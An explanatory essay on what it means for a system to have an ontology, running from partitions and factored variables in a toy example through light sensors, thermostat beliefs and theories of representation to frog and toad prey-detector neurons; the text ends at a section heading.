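# What it means for a system to have an ontology, and how complex that ontology can be

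## What it means to say that a system has an ontology

Researchers in artificial intelligence and the theory of agents use "the ontology of a system" to mean the set of distinctions the system draws in its world and the way those distinctions are organised. A person who can tell a chair from a table has both categories in her ontology. A thermostat has a much smaller ontology, because it distinguishes only between rooms below the set temperature and all other rooms. It responds the same way to a ballroom and a broom cupboard if both are at 15 degrees.

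The idea matters most to people who want to say what a machine believes or aims at. The distinctions a system draws limit what its beliefs and goals can be about. If it does not distinguish people from mannequins, it cannot have a goal that concerns only people. Researchers use the term "ontology identification" for working out what distinctions a system draws, and "ontology mismatch" for the difficulty of translating between those distinctions and human ones. They mainly have in mind neural networks, programs whose internal settings are learned from data rather than specified by a programmer. Both problems presuppose that the system has an ontology. People disagree about how much of an ontology such systems have and how anyone could tell, partly because of the word itself.

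### Three senses of the word

The word "ontology" was first used in philosophy, as the name of a field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* gives the usual definition, "the study of what there is". Philosophers in this field ask what reality ultimately consists of, what categories its constituents fall into and how they relate. For example, they ask whether a table has parts in time as well as in space. An answer to such a question can be false, because reality may differ from what it describes.

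Computer scientists borrowed the word for something more like a dictionary. In 1993, the computer scientist Tom Gruber defined an ontology as "a specification of a conceptualization". It is a written statement of the kinds of thing that a piece of software deals with and how they relate. The statement may be a plain glossary or a set of logical formulas from which a program can draw conclusions. People write ontologies so that a symbol keeps one meaning as different programmers work on the code, and so that separate systems can exchange data. The categories depend on what the software is for, so two ontologies of the same subject can differ without either being mistaken. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, software that warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs needs the category "interaction" and not much chemistry, while software for synthesising drugs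 may not have that category at all. Builders can even define things they don't believe exist, for example by writing a rule that every unicorn has a horn as one of its parts.

The third sense, the one at issue here, concerns what is inside an agent. LessWrong's *Ontology*, a reference entry on a forum where researchers discuss how to make AI systems act as people intend, defines an agent's ontology as a collection of sets of possible objects. Alice has a set of things that she counts as chairs. Bob has his own, and because the two sets nearly coincide, Alice can talk to Bob about chairs and predict how he will interpret a room. According to the entry, both ontologies must also be sparse. If Alice's mind held an astronomical number of overlapping sets, a few chairs would belong to countless sets at once, and she and Bob could generalise from them differently.

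In an expert system, the second and third senses are nearly the same. Mycin, a medical program from the 1970s, used categories of disease and symptom that its builders had typed in, and anyone could open the file and read them. A trained neural network has no such file, so researchers have to infer its ontology from its behaviour or internal activity, and they may infer wrongly.

### A formula and two replies to it

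Behind much talk of an agent's ontology lies a picture of thought in two stages. Sense data come in, and the first stage re-expresses them as objects and categories. The second stage reasons about those objects and categories in the light of the agent's beliefs and values, and selects an action. A post on the LessWrong forum in 2023 put this picture into a formula. Write F for the whole system and x for its input. The system has an ontology O if there is also a reasoner R such that

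F(x) = R(O(x)).

The function O maps each input to a description in some intermediate space, and the function R maps each description to an output. For example, a camera pointed at a hut might be connected to a bell that should ring whenever the lamp is on and the door is open. The input x is a picture, perhaps a million numbers that each give the brightness of one dot. O maps the picture to a description such as "on, open", and R maps that description to one of two outputs, ringing the bell or leaving it silent.

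The definition places no constraints on O, but R must correspond, parameter for parameter, to some process that looks like symbolic reasoning. One example is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows and probabilities record how each variable depends on others. Another is a Markov logic network, which attaches weights to logical rules.

The formula has a looser and a stricter reading. On the looser one, a system has an ontology if some O and R would together give the same outputs as F, however F actually computes them. Suppose the camera uses a gigantic table that pairs every possible picture with "ring" or "do not ring". No step in the lookup produces the word "open", but a two-stage procedure would ring the bell on the same occasions, so the camera has an ontology in this sense. On the stricter reading, the program is a long chain of elementary arithmetic operations, and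 there must be a number k such that the first k operations make up O and the remaining ones make up a proper reasoner. An ontology in this sense already exists inside the program, and finding it means finding k. The camera with the table has no such ontology, because the lookup never works out the states of the lamp and the door before it works out whether to ring the bell.

The looser reading is too permissive. O could produce the final answer, so that its "description" of a picture is already the verdict "ring", and R could merely pass that verdict on. Every system would then satisfy the formula, unless the conditions on R rule out such a trivial R, and it is not obvious that they do. The post expressed scepticism and raised the possibility that neural networks have no ontology of this kind, or have several.

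Two replies to the post used the word "ontology" differently. On one view, an ontology is just categorisation, or telling one thing from another. A sensor that sets the voltage on a wire high when more than a certain amount of light falls on it, and low otherwise, already has an ontology on this view, because it relates its output to its surroundings. People who argue about ontologies may then understand the notion well enough but misjudge how complex an ontology they can claim for a given system.

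The other reply endorsed the formula as a toy example and added two more. In the first, a learner's hypotheses about the world are computer programs, and its ontology consists of the variables and functions defined inside a program. In the second, a learner explains its sense data by quantities it never observes, and its ontology consists of those quantities and their relations to the data and to one another. The reply's main point was that an ontology is mostly a matter of how an agent factors its models, and it said that neither added example makes this plain enough.

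The formula fits both views. Any function O sorts inputs into groups, since two pictures belong together whenever O gives them the same description, and the categorising view requires only this sorting. The factoring view concerns how the descriptions are structured. O might give each picture one of four labels, or a pair of answers, one about the lamp and one about the door, and it would distinguish the same pictures either way.

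### Counting the ways to divide a small world

Suppose the hut has one lamp, which is on or off, and one door, which is open or closed, and that nothing else about it matters. Then four situations are possible.

A partition puts each situation into exactly one group, and a system that draws a partition treats all members of a group alike. Four situations allow 15 partitions. One puts all four situations in a single group, and a system with this partition does not distinguish between any of them. Another puts each situation in its own group. Four partitions separate one situation from the other three, three split the situations into two pairs, and six group two situations together and leave each of the other two in its own group. The bell, which rings only for "on, open", draws one of the four partitions that separate one situation from the rest.

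A variable is a quantity that takes one value in each situation. For example, "lamp" is a variable with the values on and off. Each variable partitions situations by grouping those with the same value, and relabelling the values doesn't change the partition. Alice's sets also define partitions. "Chair" divides possible objects into chairs and everything else, and "wooden" divides them into wooden objects and everything else. The overlap between the two sets isn't a problem, because the two partitions together sort objects into four groups.

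In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Filan interviewed a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has built a theory of time and abstraction on factorisation. Garrabrant treats a partition as a question, such as "what is the lamp doing?", and its groups as the possible answers. A factorisation is a set of such questions, none of them trivial, such that any choice of one answer to each question picks out exactly one situation. The questions are called its factors. Filan gives the example of a plane, where the questions are a point's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and every pair of answers fixes a single point. The groups in a partition add up to the whole, while the numbers of answers in a factorisation multiply, so in the hut two questions with two answers each give four situations.

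The remaining way to split the situations into two pairs works as well as the obvious factors, "lamp" and "door". It groups the situations by whether lamp and door agree, where "on" agrees with "open" and "off" with "closed".

| Lamp | Door | Lamp and door agree |
|---|---|---|
| on | open | yes |
| on | closed | no |
| off | open | no |
| off | closed | yes |

Without the middle column, the lamp and the agreement still determine the situation. If the lamp is on and the lamp and door disagree, the door is closed. Without the first column, the door and the agreement determine it too. So there are three ways to cross two two-way splits: lamp with door, lamp with agreement, and door with agreement. All three columns together are not a factorisation, because three two-way questions have eight combinations of answers and the hut has only four situations. Some combinations, such as "on, open, disagree",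 match no situation.

The definition also admits a fourth and rather empty case, the single question "which of the four is it?", with four answers. The remaining 11 of the 15 partitions categorise the hut but can never be factors of it. The bell's question is one of these, because any second two-way question would have to split its group of three situations into two groups of one each, which is impossible.

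"Agreement" can be built up from the lamp and the door, but the door can also be built up from the lamp and "agreement". The door is open when the lamp is on and the two agree, or when the lamp is off and they disagree. The two constructions are equally long, so counting can't show which property is artificial, although the probabilities of the four situations sometimes can. Garrabrant makes a similar distinction for strings of five bits, where he treats the value of each bit as a primitive question and whether the first two bits match as a question built up from those. But he describes the primitive questions as a preferred basis, and preferring one basis over another is a choice.

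The number of options grows quickly as the world gets larger. If the hut also has a window that can be open or shut, there are eight possible situations, with 4,140 partitions and 840 ways of crossing three two-way splits.

### Why categorising is not factorising

Three devices could watch the hut, each distinguishing all four situations. The first has a dial with positions A, B, C and D, one for each situation. The second has two switches, one following the lamp and one following the door. The third also has two switches, but one follows the lamp and the other follows the agreement. The devices are identical as categorisers because they all draw the finest partition, and an engineer could connect any of them to the bell so that it rang on the same occasions.

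The three devices differ in how they register changes in the hut and in what they have to learn. If somebody turns the lamp off and leaves the door alone, one switch moves on the second device and both switches move on the third. If a draught comes in whenever the door is open, the second device can learn this as a rule about one switch. The third needs a rule about both switches together, and the first has to learn the rule twice, for two dial positions with no visible connection. The rule that a burning lamp drains the battery is easy for both devices with switches but awkward for the dial.

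So the number of categories is a poor guide to how a system organises them. A system could distinguish a million situations with twenty two-way variables or with a million unrelated labels. Entropy, the standard measure of information, doesn't show how the categories are organised either. The entropy of a variable is the average amount of information that its value supplies. In bits, it is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the variable's values, where p is each value's probability. If the four situations are equally probable, "lamp" and "door" each have an entropy of one bit, and the full situation has two. The bell, silent three times out of four, has about 0.81 bits. The dial has two bits, and so does either pair of switches.

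### Variables that nobody observes

The factors so far have all been visible from outside the hut, but many models of the world also contain variables that are not. Suppose a watcher records the lamp and the door over many evenings and finds that they agree far more often than they would by chance. She might suspect that an unseen keeper is sometimes in and sometimes out. The lamp and the door are her observables, the quantities she receives as data. The keeper's presence is a latent variable, which she includes in her model to explain the data.

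A generative model specifies how the latent variables give rise to the observables. In one such model, the keeper is in on half of all evenings. When he is in, the lamp is on with probability 0.9 and the door is open with probability 0.9, independently. When he is out, both probabilities are 0.1, again independently. These numbers determine how often each situation occurs. The probability that the lamp is on and the door is open is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. It would be 0.25 if the lamp and door were unrelated.

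In this model, a lit lamp raises the probability that the door is open from 0.5 to 0.82. But if we already know that the keeper is in, the door is open with probability 0.9 whether the lamp is on or off. The lamp and the door are conditionally independent given whether the keeper is in. Each has one bit of entropy, but the pair has about 1.68 bits rather than two because the lamp and the door share about 0.32 bits of information. The keeper's presence or absence accounts for all of this shared information.

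Conditional independence lets an agent divide a model into separate parts. The watcher can keep one part for the keeper's habits, one for the lamp given the keeper and one for the door given the keeper. If someone fits a stiffer hinge to the door, she needs to revise only the last part. With two observables, the divided model takes five probabilities, while a plain table of the four situations takes three. With ten binary signs of the keeper's presence, the divided model takes 21 and the table takes 1,023. On the factoring view, an agent's ontology lies in divisions of this kind, which may involve variables that appear nowhere in the data.

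### Four questions for any system

Anyone who claims that a system has an ontology must first explain which situations lead it to the same response or internal state, and which lead it to different ones. The bell divides situations into two groups, and on the categorising view this is already an ontology.

On the factoring view, it also matters whether those distinctions divide into separable variables, as they do in the devices with switches, or form one undivided list, like the positions on the dial. If they divide, it matters what fixes that division rather than another. A designer may have fixed it by connecting one switch to the lamp and another to the door. The statistics of the world or the system's learning procedure may favour it. Or nothing in the system may fix it, and an observer may have found "lamp" and "door" convenient words.

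The evidence limits how complex an ontology we can claim. A bell that rings in one situation out of four is evidence only of a two-way partition. To claim that the device has a separate variable for the door, we have to find a component inside the device that follows the door regardless of the lamp, then move that component by hand and check that the bell responds as it would to the door itself.

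## A light sensor with one threshold

A photocell sits on a post beside a road. The more light falls on it, the more current it passes, and a small circuit compares that current with a threshold. When the light exceeds 50 lux, about the level in a dim living room, the circuit puts five volts on an output wire. Otherwise it puts none. The wire runs to a street lamp, which is on when the voltage is zero.

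The sensor sorts every possible scene into two groups. One includes a June noon, a grey afternoon and headlights pointing straight at the sensor, and the other includes everything from deep dusk to total darkness. How similar two scenes are has little effect on whether they share a group. Light of 51 lux produces the same voltage as light of 100,000 lux, but a different voltage from light of 49 lux, even though most people could not tell 49 and 51 lux apart.

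The groups also don't correspond to the variables a person would use to describe the scene. A candle gives about one lux at one metre, and the light falls off with the square of the distance, so 60 candles at one metre and 240 candles at two metres both put about 60 lux on the photocell. The number of candles and their distance are separate variables, but the sensor has no state that tracks either one. It makes only one two-way distinction, which can't be divided into separate variables. This is the trivial case of the formula F(x) = R(O(x)), in which R only passes along O's output.

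Whoever set the sensor's threshold decided which light levels it separates, and anyone can find that threshold with a dimmer switch and a voltmeter. Because people can check what the sensor tells apart, any dispute over whether it has an ontology must be about what else an ontology requires.

### Measuring the sensor in bits

Mutual information measures how closely the voltage follows the light. Call the light X, with the values bright and dark, and the voltage Y, with the values high and low. Then

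I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the voltage and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains in it, on average, for someone who already knows the light. Exchanging X and Y gives the same number, so the formula also measures how much a voltmeter reading reduces uncertainty about the light.

Suppose that half of all scenes are bright. A perfect sensor's voltage has one bit of entropy, and none of it remains for someone who knows the light, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Now suppose that a loose contact produces the wrong voltage 10% of the time, in bright and dark scenes alike. The voltage is still high half the time, so H(Y) is still 1. But someone who knows the light is left with

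0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits,

and the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits. One wrong reading in ten costs nearly half the information, because the voltmeter gives no sign of which readings are wrong.

At an error rate of 50% the mutual information is zero. As the error rate increases further, the mutual information rises again, and a sensor that is wrong every time carries a full bit, since anyone who knows about the fault can reverse the reading. Mutual information doesn't distinguish right readings from wrong ones. Saying that the sensor "errs" also requires an assumption about what the voltage is supposed to show.

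The figure also depends on the surroundings. In a cupboard that is open a tenth of the time, a perfect sensor carries 0.47 bits about whether the light is above or below its threshold. The same sensor, with the same threshold, carries none in a sealed cupboard.

How much information extra sensors add depends on where they point. If n perfect sensors each face a different lamp, and the lamps are unrelated and each lit half the time, the sensors together distinguish 2ⁿ situations and carry n bits. If each sensor errs independently 10% of the time, they carry 0.53n bits. But if they all face the same lamp, extra sensors can only compensate for one another's errors. One sensor with a 10% error rate carries 0.53 bits about the lamp, two carry 0.74 and three carry 0.86, and no number of them can carry more than one bit.

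Three sensors in the same light can also have three different thresholds. Their voltages could combine in eight ways, but only four combinations occur, because light that exceeds one threshold also exceeds any lower one. Together the sensors form a single brightness scale with four steps, so the three wires don't represent three separate factors.

### Beliefs for a thermostat

The case for taking such small devices seriously goes back to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979), which ascribed beliefs to thermostats, partly, as McCarthy admitted, to provoke. His thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and leaves it alone in between. In McCarthy's account, the thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its one goal is that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs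 about anything else, including whether the heat is on.

McCarthy bases his defence on information. Having information about a machine requires a space of possibilities, and an ascription must help to distinguish the machine's present state from its earlier states or those it would be in under other conditions. "It believes the room is too cold" does that. For McCarthy, an ascription is legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone to understand, predict or repair the machine. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither belief was to blame, because a stuck valve had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water.

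McCarthy also considered describing the thermostat as having one belief about what the temperature should be and another about what it is. This description factors differently from the three-belief version, which has a single variable with three values. Here there are two variables, and "too cold" follows from comparing them. He found it unclear which description was better, though he preferred to speak of beliefs about the temperature if the thermometer might be faulty. Looking inside the thermostat can help to decide. If a dial moves one part and the heat of the room moves another, the setting and the reading are separate factors in the device, and a repairer can move each by hand. If the maker fixed the threshold permanently, only the reading can vary.

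One of his tests for a good ascription is economy, which means preferring a smaller set of beliefs if it accounts for everything the machine does as well as a larger set. This test rules out beliefs about Waterloo, and it rules out any beliefs at all for stones, which neither change nor behave. He also did not think that a thermostat understands the concept "too cold". The English phrase has an internal structure that nothing in the thermostat needs to match.

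Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, reduced the content further. For him, a believer is any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there predicts nothing we didn't already know. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is slightly more useful. Dennett first grants it about half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler, then points out that the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. All it can believe is that some A is too F or too G. The same applies to the road sensor, since replacing its photocell with a microphone would turn "bright" into "loud" without changing the rest of the circuit.

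Dennett then adds to the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear to hear someone say how cold the room is, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also chooses its fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to a water tank without reorganising it, until in practice only one interpretation of its states fits. By then, he says, it has beliefs about heat and about this room. On this account, what a detector's categories refer to depends on how many such connections it has to its surroundings. Biologists face the same question of reference with the frog's prey detector.

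### The objection that mind is everywhere

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher Searle rejected McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. He argued that tools are extensions of human purposes, so people naturally describe them in terms borrowed from their users, as when they say a door "knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell". Such metaphors don't prove that the tools have beliefs. If thermostats literally had beliefs, he argued, so would telephones, adding machines and light switches, and the mind would be everywhere. For Searle, a science of the mind ought to explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and a theory that gives beliefs to all of them can't.

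In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replied that he had never said that all machinery believes. He argued that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when it best expresses what someone knows about the system, which is sometimes true of thermostats. For example, a parent can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will understand. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which a number system should include even though nobody would need one to deal with sets that small.

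Ascribing beliefs only when we need to answers the objection that light switches must have beliefs, but it makes the ascription depend on who is making it. A child may need to speak of the thermostat's beliefs, while an engineer who understands the mechanism does not. Dennett considered the same difficulty and answered that we are free to choose whether to treat a system as having beliefs, but that how well this strategy predicts its behavior is an objective matter. The difficulty is harder to dismiss when an observer credits a device with a whole model of its surroundings, as some do with the steam engine governor.

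Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter condition. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those episodes, but saying that the animal wants food groups them together. The road sensor fails this test because one comparison of currents explains every time the lamp comes on. McCarthy's partial answer was that thermostats' beliefs vary less than the mechanisms they use to measure and represent temperature. That is a reason to use the word "belief" when describing thermostats in general, but a much weaker reason to use it for one thermostat whose workings we understand.

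Searle acknowledged that he was asserting, without argument, that thermostats have no beliefs. Even if he was right, his objection does little to undermine the idea of a minimal ontology. He pointed out that beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and none of these descriptions fits a partition. The categorising view doesn't treat partitions as evidence of a mind, so it is compatible with light switches and livers drawing them too. Searle's objection does count against inferring from the sensor's two groups that it believes something about the light.

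### Warm stones and firing pins

A stone on a sunny wall warms up in the morning and cools after dark, so its temperature covaries with the sunlight. That temperature can take many values, so it can carry more than one bit about how much sun has fallen on the wall, while the sensor's voltage can carry at most one. If covariation were enough for an ontology, the stone would have a richer one than the sensor. McCarthy's rule against ascribing beliefs to stones helps little here, because it concerned stones that don't change.

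Philosophers disagree about what counts as a representation. According to Artiga (2026), liberal views include even the firing patterns of photoreceptors, while stricter views set conditions that a mere detector cannot meet.

Fred Dretske, a philosopher whose work lies behind much of this debate, held that a state represents something only if it has the function of indicating it. He allowed that information exists in nature without anyone to use it. *Demands on a representational theory* (Ramsey, 2007) reports that, on his view, a tree's rings carry information about its age whether or not anybody notices. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that contract by different amounts, so the strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that starts the furnace. Its curvature would indicate the temperature on a workbench too, but engineers put the strip in the circuit because it does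 this, which gives the curvature the function of indicating temperature. No one uses the stone's temperature for anything. If a gardener starts feeling the stone every evening to decide whether to cover her seedlings, its warmth acquires a function in her routine, although nothing about the stone has changed.

Function also makes error possible. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* characterises receptors by their function, describing each as "set up to be set off". Suppose headlights shine on the post at midnight and the street lamp goes out. The sensor has made an error if its function is to indicate daylight, but not if its function is to indicate how much light reaches the photocell. The voltages alone don't determine which function the sensor has, so they don't determine its error rate either.

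One reply is that the strip's curvature closes the switch by physical contact, whatever the curvature indicates. The curvature's connection with temperature explains why an engineer chose the strip, but it may not explain anything the strip does now.

William Ramsey (2007) objects that a state can have a function of this sort without representing anything. *Demands on a representational theory* sets out what he calls the job description challenge, which is to explain how a state serves as a representation, in terms that natural science can accept and without emptying the word of its ordinary meaning. Describing a system in representational language doesn't meet the challenge, because people can describe anything that way. They could say that a rock stays where it is because it believes it ought to. *The receptor notion and its problems*, another chapter of the same book, argues that the notion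 of a receptor or detector isn't a useful one for cognitive science to posit.

*Representation Re-construed* lists some of his counterexamples. If reliable causation were enough, smoke would represent fire, rusting iron would represent water and oxygen, and the firing pin of a gun would represent whether the trigger is depressed. The firing pin is a problem for Dretske because it has a function, since gunsmiths put it there so that its movement would depend on the trigger, yet it seems to be only a link in a causal chain. The same could be said of the voltage on the road sensor's wire. Light raises the voltage, which turns the lamp off, and saying that the voltage "represents" something adds little to that explanation.

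*Representation Re-construed* accepts that these consequences are absurd but doubts that Ramsey is right about what cognitive scientists mean by a receptor. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, questions the contrast the objection relies on. Ramsey allows that an inner model can represent something if it shares that thing's structure, as a map does. Morgan takes the most precise account of such models from the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel. On this account, the model must preserve relations among the things it models, causal links between the two must maintain this correspondence, and the model must guide behaviour towards those things. The correspondence may be many-to-one.

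The road sensor comes close to meeting these conditions. Brighter light never produces a lower voltage than dimmer light, so the voltage preserves the order of light levels, though very coarsely. The light causes the voltage, and the voltage controls the lamp. Morgan argues that there is no real distinction between receptors and structural models. He adds that even plants contain such structures, so a theory of the mind needs something richer than either. Facchin likewise finds that some receptors satisfy the most demanding account of a structural representation, but concludes that structural representations also fail the job description challenge.

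Ward (2026) proposes that a state directing behaviour is a representation only if the system can decouple it from particular behaviours. The sensor fails this condition because a high voltage switches off the roadside lamp and has no other use.

### The photodiode and the person

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi compared a person with a device much like the road sensor to ask what the person has that the device lacks. His answer became part of integrated information theory, which tries to explain consciousness. In his example, a person and a photodiode, a small light-sensitive component, face a screen that is sometimes light and sometimes dark. The person says "light" or "dark", the photodiode triggers a beep or doesn't, and both are always right.

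The photodiode has only two states, so its response to a lit screen rules out one alternative, which gives one bit of information. A person who sees the same blank screen rules out far more. The screen could have been red, or shown a face, a page of print or any frame of any possible film, and each would have put her in a different state. Ruling out all but one of N equally likely alternatives gives log₂ N bits. The word "light" therefore stands for half of the photodiode's partition and a tiny part of hers, even though the two give the same answers in the experiment.

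But the number of alternatives can't be the whole difference. A camera chip made of a million such photodiodes has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, and hardly anyone thinks it sees. Tononi argues that the chip is really a million separate devices, because if someone cut it up, each photodiode would respond to light exactly as before. On his theory, consciousness also requires integration, which roughly means that the whole does something its parts would not do separately.

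Integration is a poor measure of how well a system's ontology divides into factors. A chip with a million photodiodes, each responding to one point of the image independently of the others, has a million separable variables but no integration.

Under version 4.0 of the theory, published in 2023, a system is conscious only if it contains causes and effects that would be lost if the system were divided into parts. An ordinary photodiode is not conscious by this standard, because the influence runs only one way, from the light to the voltage. The 2014 version counted as minimally conscious a slightly larger photodiode, with a second element that feeds back into the first.

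Many critics reject a theory with that result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that a sufficiently large grid of simple logic gates could score higher than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Searle had earlier questioned whether the information is in the system at all. An interpreter could treat the food entering a stomach as information, but that would show nothing about the stomach. Tononi tries to avoid this objection by defining integrated information through a system's effects on itself, without an outside interpreter. A person distinguishes more situations than a photodiode whether or not integration makes her conscious, so the comparison of alternatives doesn't depend on how this dispute ends.

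### What one wire can support

A partition limits everything that depends on it. If a computer receives only the sensor's present voltage, it can't respond differently to 60 lux and 60,000 lux, however much it computes, because both reach it as five volts. This is a case of the data processing inequality in information theory. If X affects Z only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. This limit is the most useful thing the minimal notion of ontology provides, and it doesn't require the voltage to represent anything.

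Little follows from the fact that a system has an ontology in the minimal sense. A system can respond differently to bright and dark scenes without having a variable for daylight or any state that could be mistaken. Stones and firing pins also draw partitions, so saying that the sensor has an ontology in this sense doesn't distinguish it from them. Dretske's condition would exclude the unused stone, but it isn't clear that it would exclude the firing pin.

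The limit on the computer applies to a single reading. If it stores the voltage once a minute, it has 1,440 readings a day, and the number of high readings varies over the year with the hours of daylight. With the date and an accurate clock, one can roughly estimate latitude from the length of the bright period and longitude from its midpoint. Ornithologists track small migrating birds this way, using tags that record light. Because no single voltage corresponds to a latitude or a season, a computer that kept track of either would need a memory and a model of how latitude or season produces the sequence of readings.

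## The frog's prey detector

The road sensor has one wire, while a frog's optic nerve has about half a million fibres, which carry signals from the retina at the back of the eye to the brain. Physiologists had studied these fibres by shining small spots of light into the eye, and found that some fire when a spot appears, some when it disappears and some at both moments. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) doubted that spots of light were the right test for an animal that lives on insects. A frog will starve among motionless food but leap at a dangled scrap of meat or almost any other small thing that moves.

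The experimenters held a leopard frog still on a cork platform and put an electrode either into its optic nerve or into the tectum, the part of the brain where the nerve ends. They placed a grey aluminium hemisphere in front of one eye. They moved a magnet over the outside to drag discs, strips and insect-sized objects across the inside while recording from the nerve fibres.

Each fibre responded to events in one patch of the scene, and nearly all the fibres fell into four classes. Contrast detectors fire when a sharp edge enters a patch about 2 degrees across, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length, and keep firing if the edge stops there. Convexity detectors cover somewhat larger patches and fire when a small dark object with a curved edge moves in. Moving-edge detectors cover about 12 degrees and fire at any edge, but only while it moves. Dimming detectors cover about 15 degrees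 and fire when the light dims. Turning the lamp down by a factor of 300 made little difference to any of these responses.

The convexity detectors impressed the experimenters most. A dark square 8 degrees wide produced no response when it moved edge first across a 7-degree patch, but a good response when it moved corner first. A colour photograph of grass and flowers produced no response when waved in front of the eye. The fibre fired strongly when the experimenters moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but did not fire when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

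### Four channels, or four variables?

The fibres are mixed together in the optic nerve, but in the tectum each class ends in its own layer, and each layer is a map of the retina. The four maps are aligned, so a single point in the scene corresponds to four spots, one above another. Depth in the tectum depends on the kind of feature, and position across it depends on where the feature is. Lettvin and colleagues cut the optic nerve in a few frogs, and after about three months the fibres had grown back to the right places and layers. The separation between the kind of feature and its location therefore results from how the frog's nervous system grows, and doesn't depend on how an observer describes it.

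It is less clear that the four features are separate factors, whose values can occur in any combination. Two of the classes come close. A convexity detector and a moving-edge detector that cover the same patch can show all four combinations of firing and not firing, as with the two switches in the hut. Both fire when a beetle walks in, and only the convexity detector keeps firing when the beetle stops. Only the moving-edge detector fires when a long straight edge sweeps past, and neither fires at a motionless lawn.

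The pattern fails when the other two classes are included. A beetle at the centre of the patch has a sharp edge, so the contrast detector fires too. A dark object also dims the patch as it crosses, and the dimming detector responds more strongly to larger objects. One beetle can therefore change all four signals, much as turning off the lamp moved both switches on the device that tracked "lamp" and "agreement". The classes also overlap, since some convexity detectors respond to edges that are almost straight. The eye extracts more than these four classes detect. *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog*, by the same authors, calls their account incomplete because it left out colour and shading.

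The frog's brain may not use the channels separately. Lettvin and colleagues recorded cells deeper in the tectum, and found none that behaved like a fibre of the optic nerve. They suggested that a cell reaching up through all four layers could use the combination of signals at each point, which they called a "fourfold signature". An area where the signature stays nearly constant, surrounded by areas where it differs, probably corresponds to a single object.

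### A strip that is prey in one direction only

Jörg-Peter Ewert, a German zoologist, studied how toads combine such features. *Question of Prey Feature Detectors* (Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim, 1978) compares recordings from nerve cells with experiments on the behaviour of common toads. In these experiments, a black square with sides of 2.5 millimetres moved around a toad at a distance of 7 centimetres. The experimenters then stretched the square to 2, 4, 8 and 10 times its length, either along its direction of movement, so that it travelled like a worm, or across it. A toad begins its attack by turning towards the prey, so they counted turns per minute in 20 toads.

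The toads preferred the strips that moved lengthwise. When the strip moved crosswise, the rate of turning fell steadily as the strip got longer. Ewert and his colleagues measured the preference as

D = (W − A) / (W + A),

where W is the average response to a strip moving lengthwise and A is the average response to the same strip moving crosswise. D is 1 for a toad that responds only to the lengthwise strip and 0 for one that makes no distinction. A toad that turned 30 times a minute towards one and 10 times towards the other would score 0.5.

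A strip is worm-like to the toad when its orientation agrees with its motion, whatever direction it travels across the toad's field of view. A horizontal strip is worm-like when it moves horizontally but not when it moves vertically, and the reverse is true of a vertical strip. In the hut, "agreement" looked artificial, but it is useful to a hunting toad because worms and beetles travel along their own long axis.

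Ewert and colleagues then looked for nerve cells whose firing followed the same pattern. Retinal cells matched the toads' behaviour imperfectly. The best match was a class of cells in the tectum, whose firing had a correlation of 0.9 with the rate of turning for both kinds of strip. No cell, even in this class, fired for only one shape. Ewert reports in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* that, in later recordings from freely moving toads, a tectal cell fired a burst just before the toad turned towards a lengthwise strip, but gave only one or two impulses when the same strip moved crosswise.

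In Ewert's account, these cells receive excitation that reflects an object's length along its path, and inhibition from a neighbouring region, the pretectum, that reflects its width across the path. If he is right, the toad's brain represents the moving strip by these two dimensions, whereas a person might have chosen orientation and direction of travel.

The evidence for this claim goes beyond correlation. When the experimenters destroyed the pretectum on one side, a tectal cell that had ignored crosswise strips fired strongly in response to them, and the toad turned to catch them. Electrically stimulating the tectum triggered prey-catching with no prey in sight, and stimulating the pretectum triggered escape. Interventions like these would show whether the bell in the hut has a separate variable for the door. But destroying the pretectum also abolished escape. The result shows that the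 toad needs the pretectum to reject crosswise strips, but not whether anything there responds to width alone.

The tectal cells also avoid a confusion like the road sensor's between a few near candles and many distant ones. In a freely moving toad, retinal cells respond to the angle an object takes up in the visual field, so they can respond the same way to a small near square and a large distant one. The tectal cells respond to an object's actual size.

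Ewert prefers to call the tectal cells prey detectors rather than worm detectors, because beetles, woodlice and millipedes also fit the category. He found the preference for lengthwise strips strongest in common toads and weakest in water frogs, so the toad's two factors may not apply to the frog. In either animal, one can still question whether the category is *prey*.

### Fly, food, or small dark moving thing

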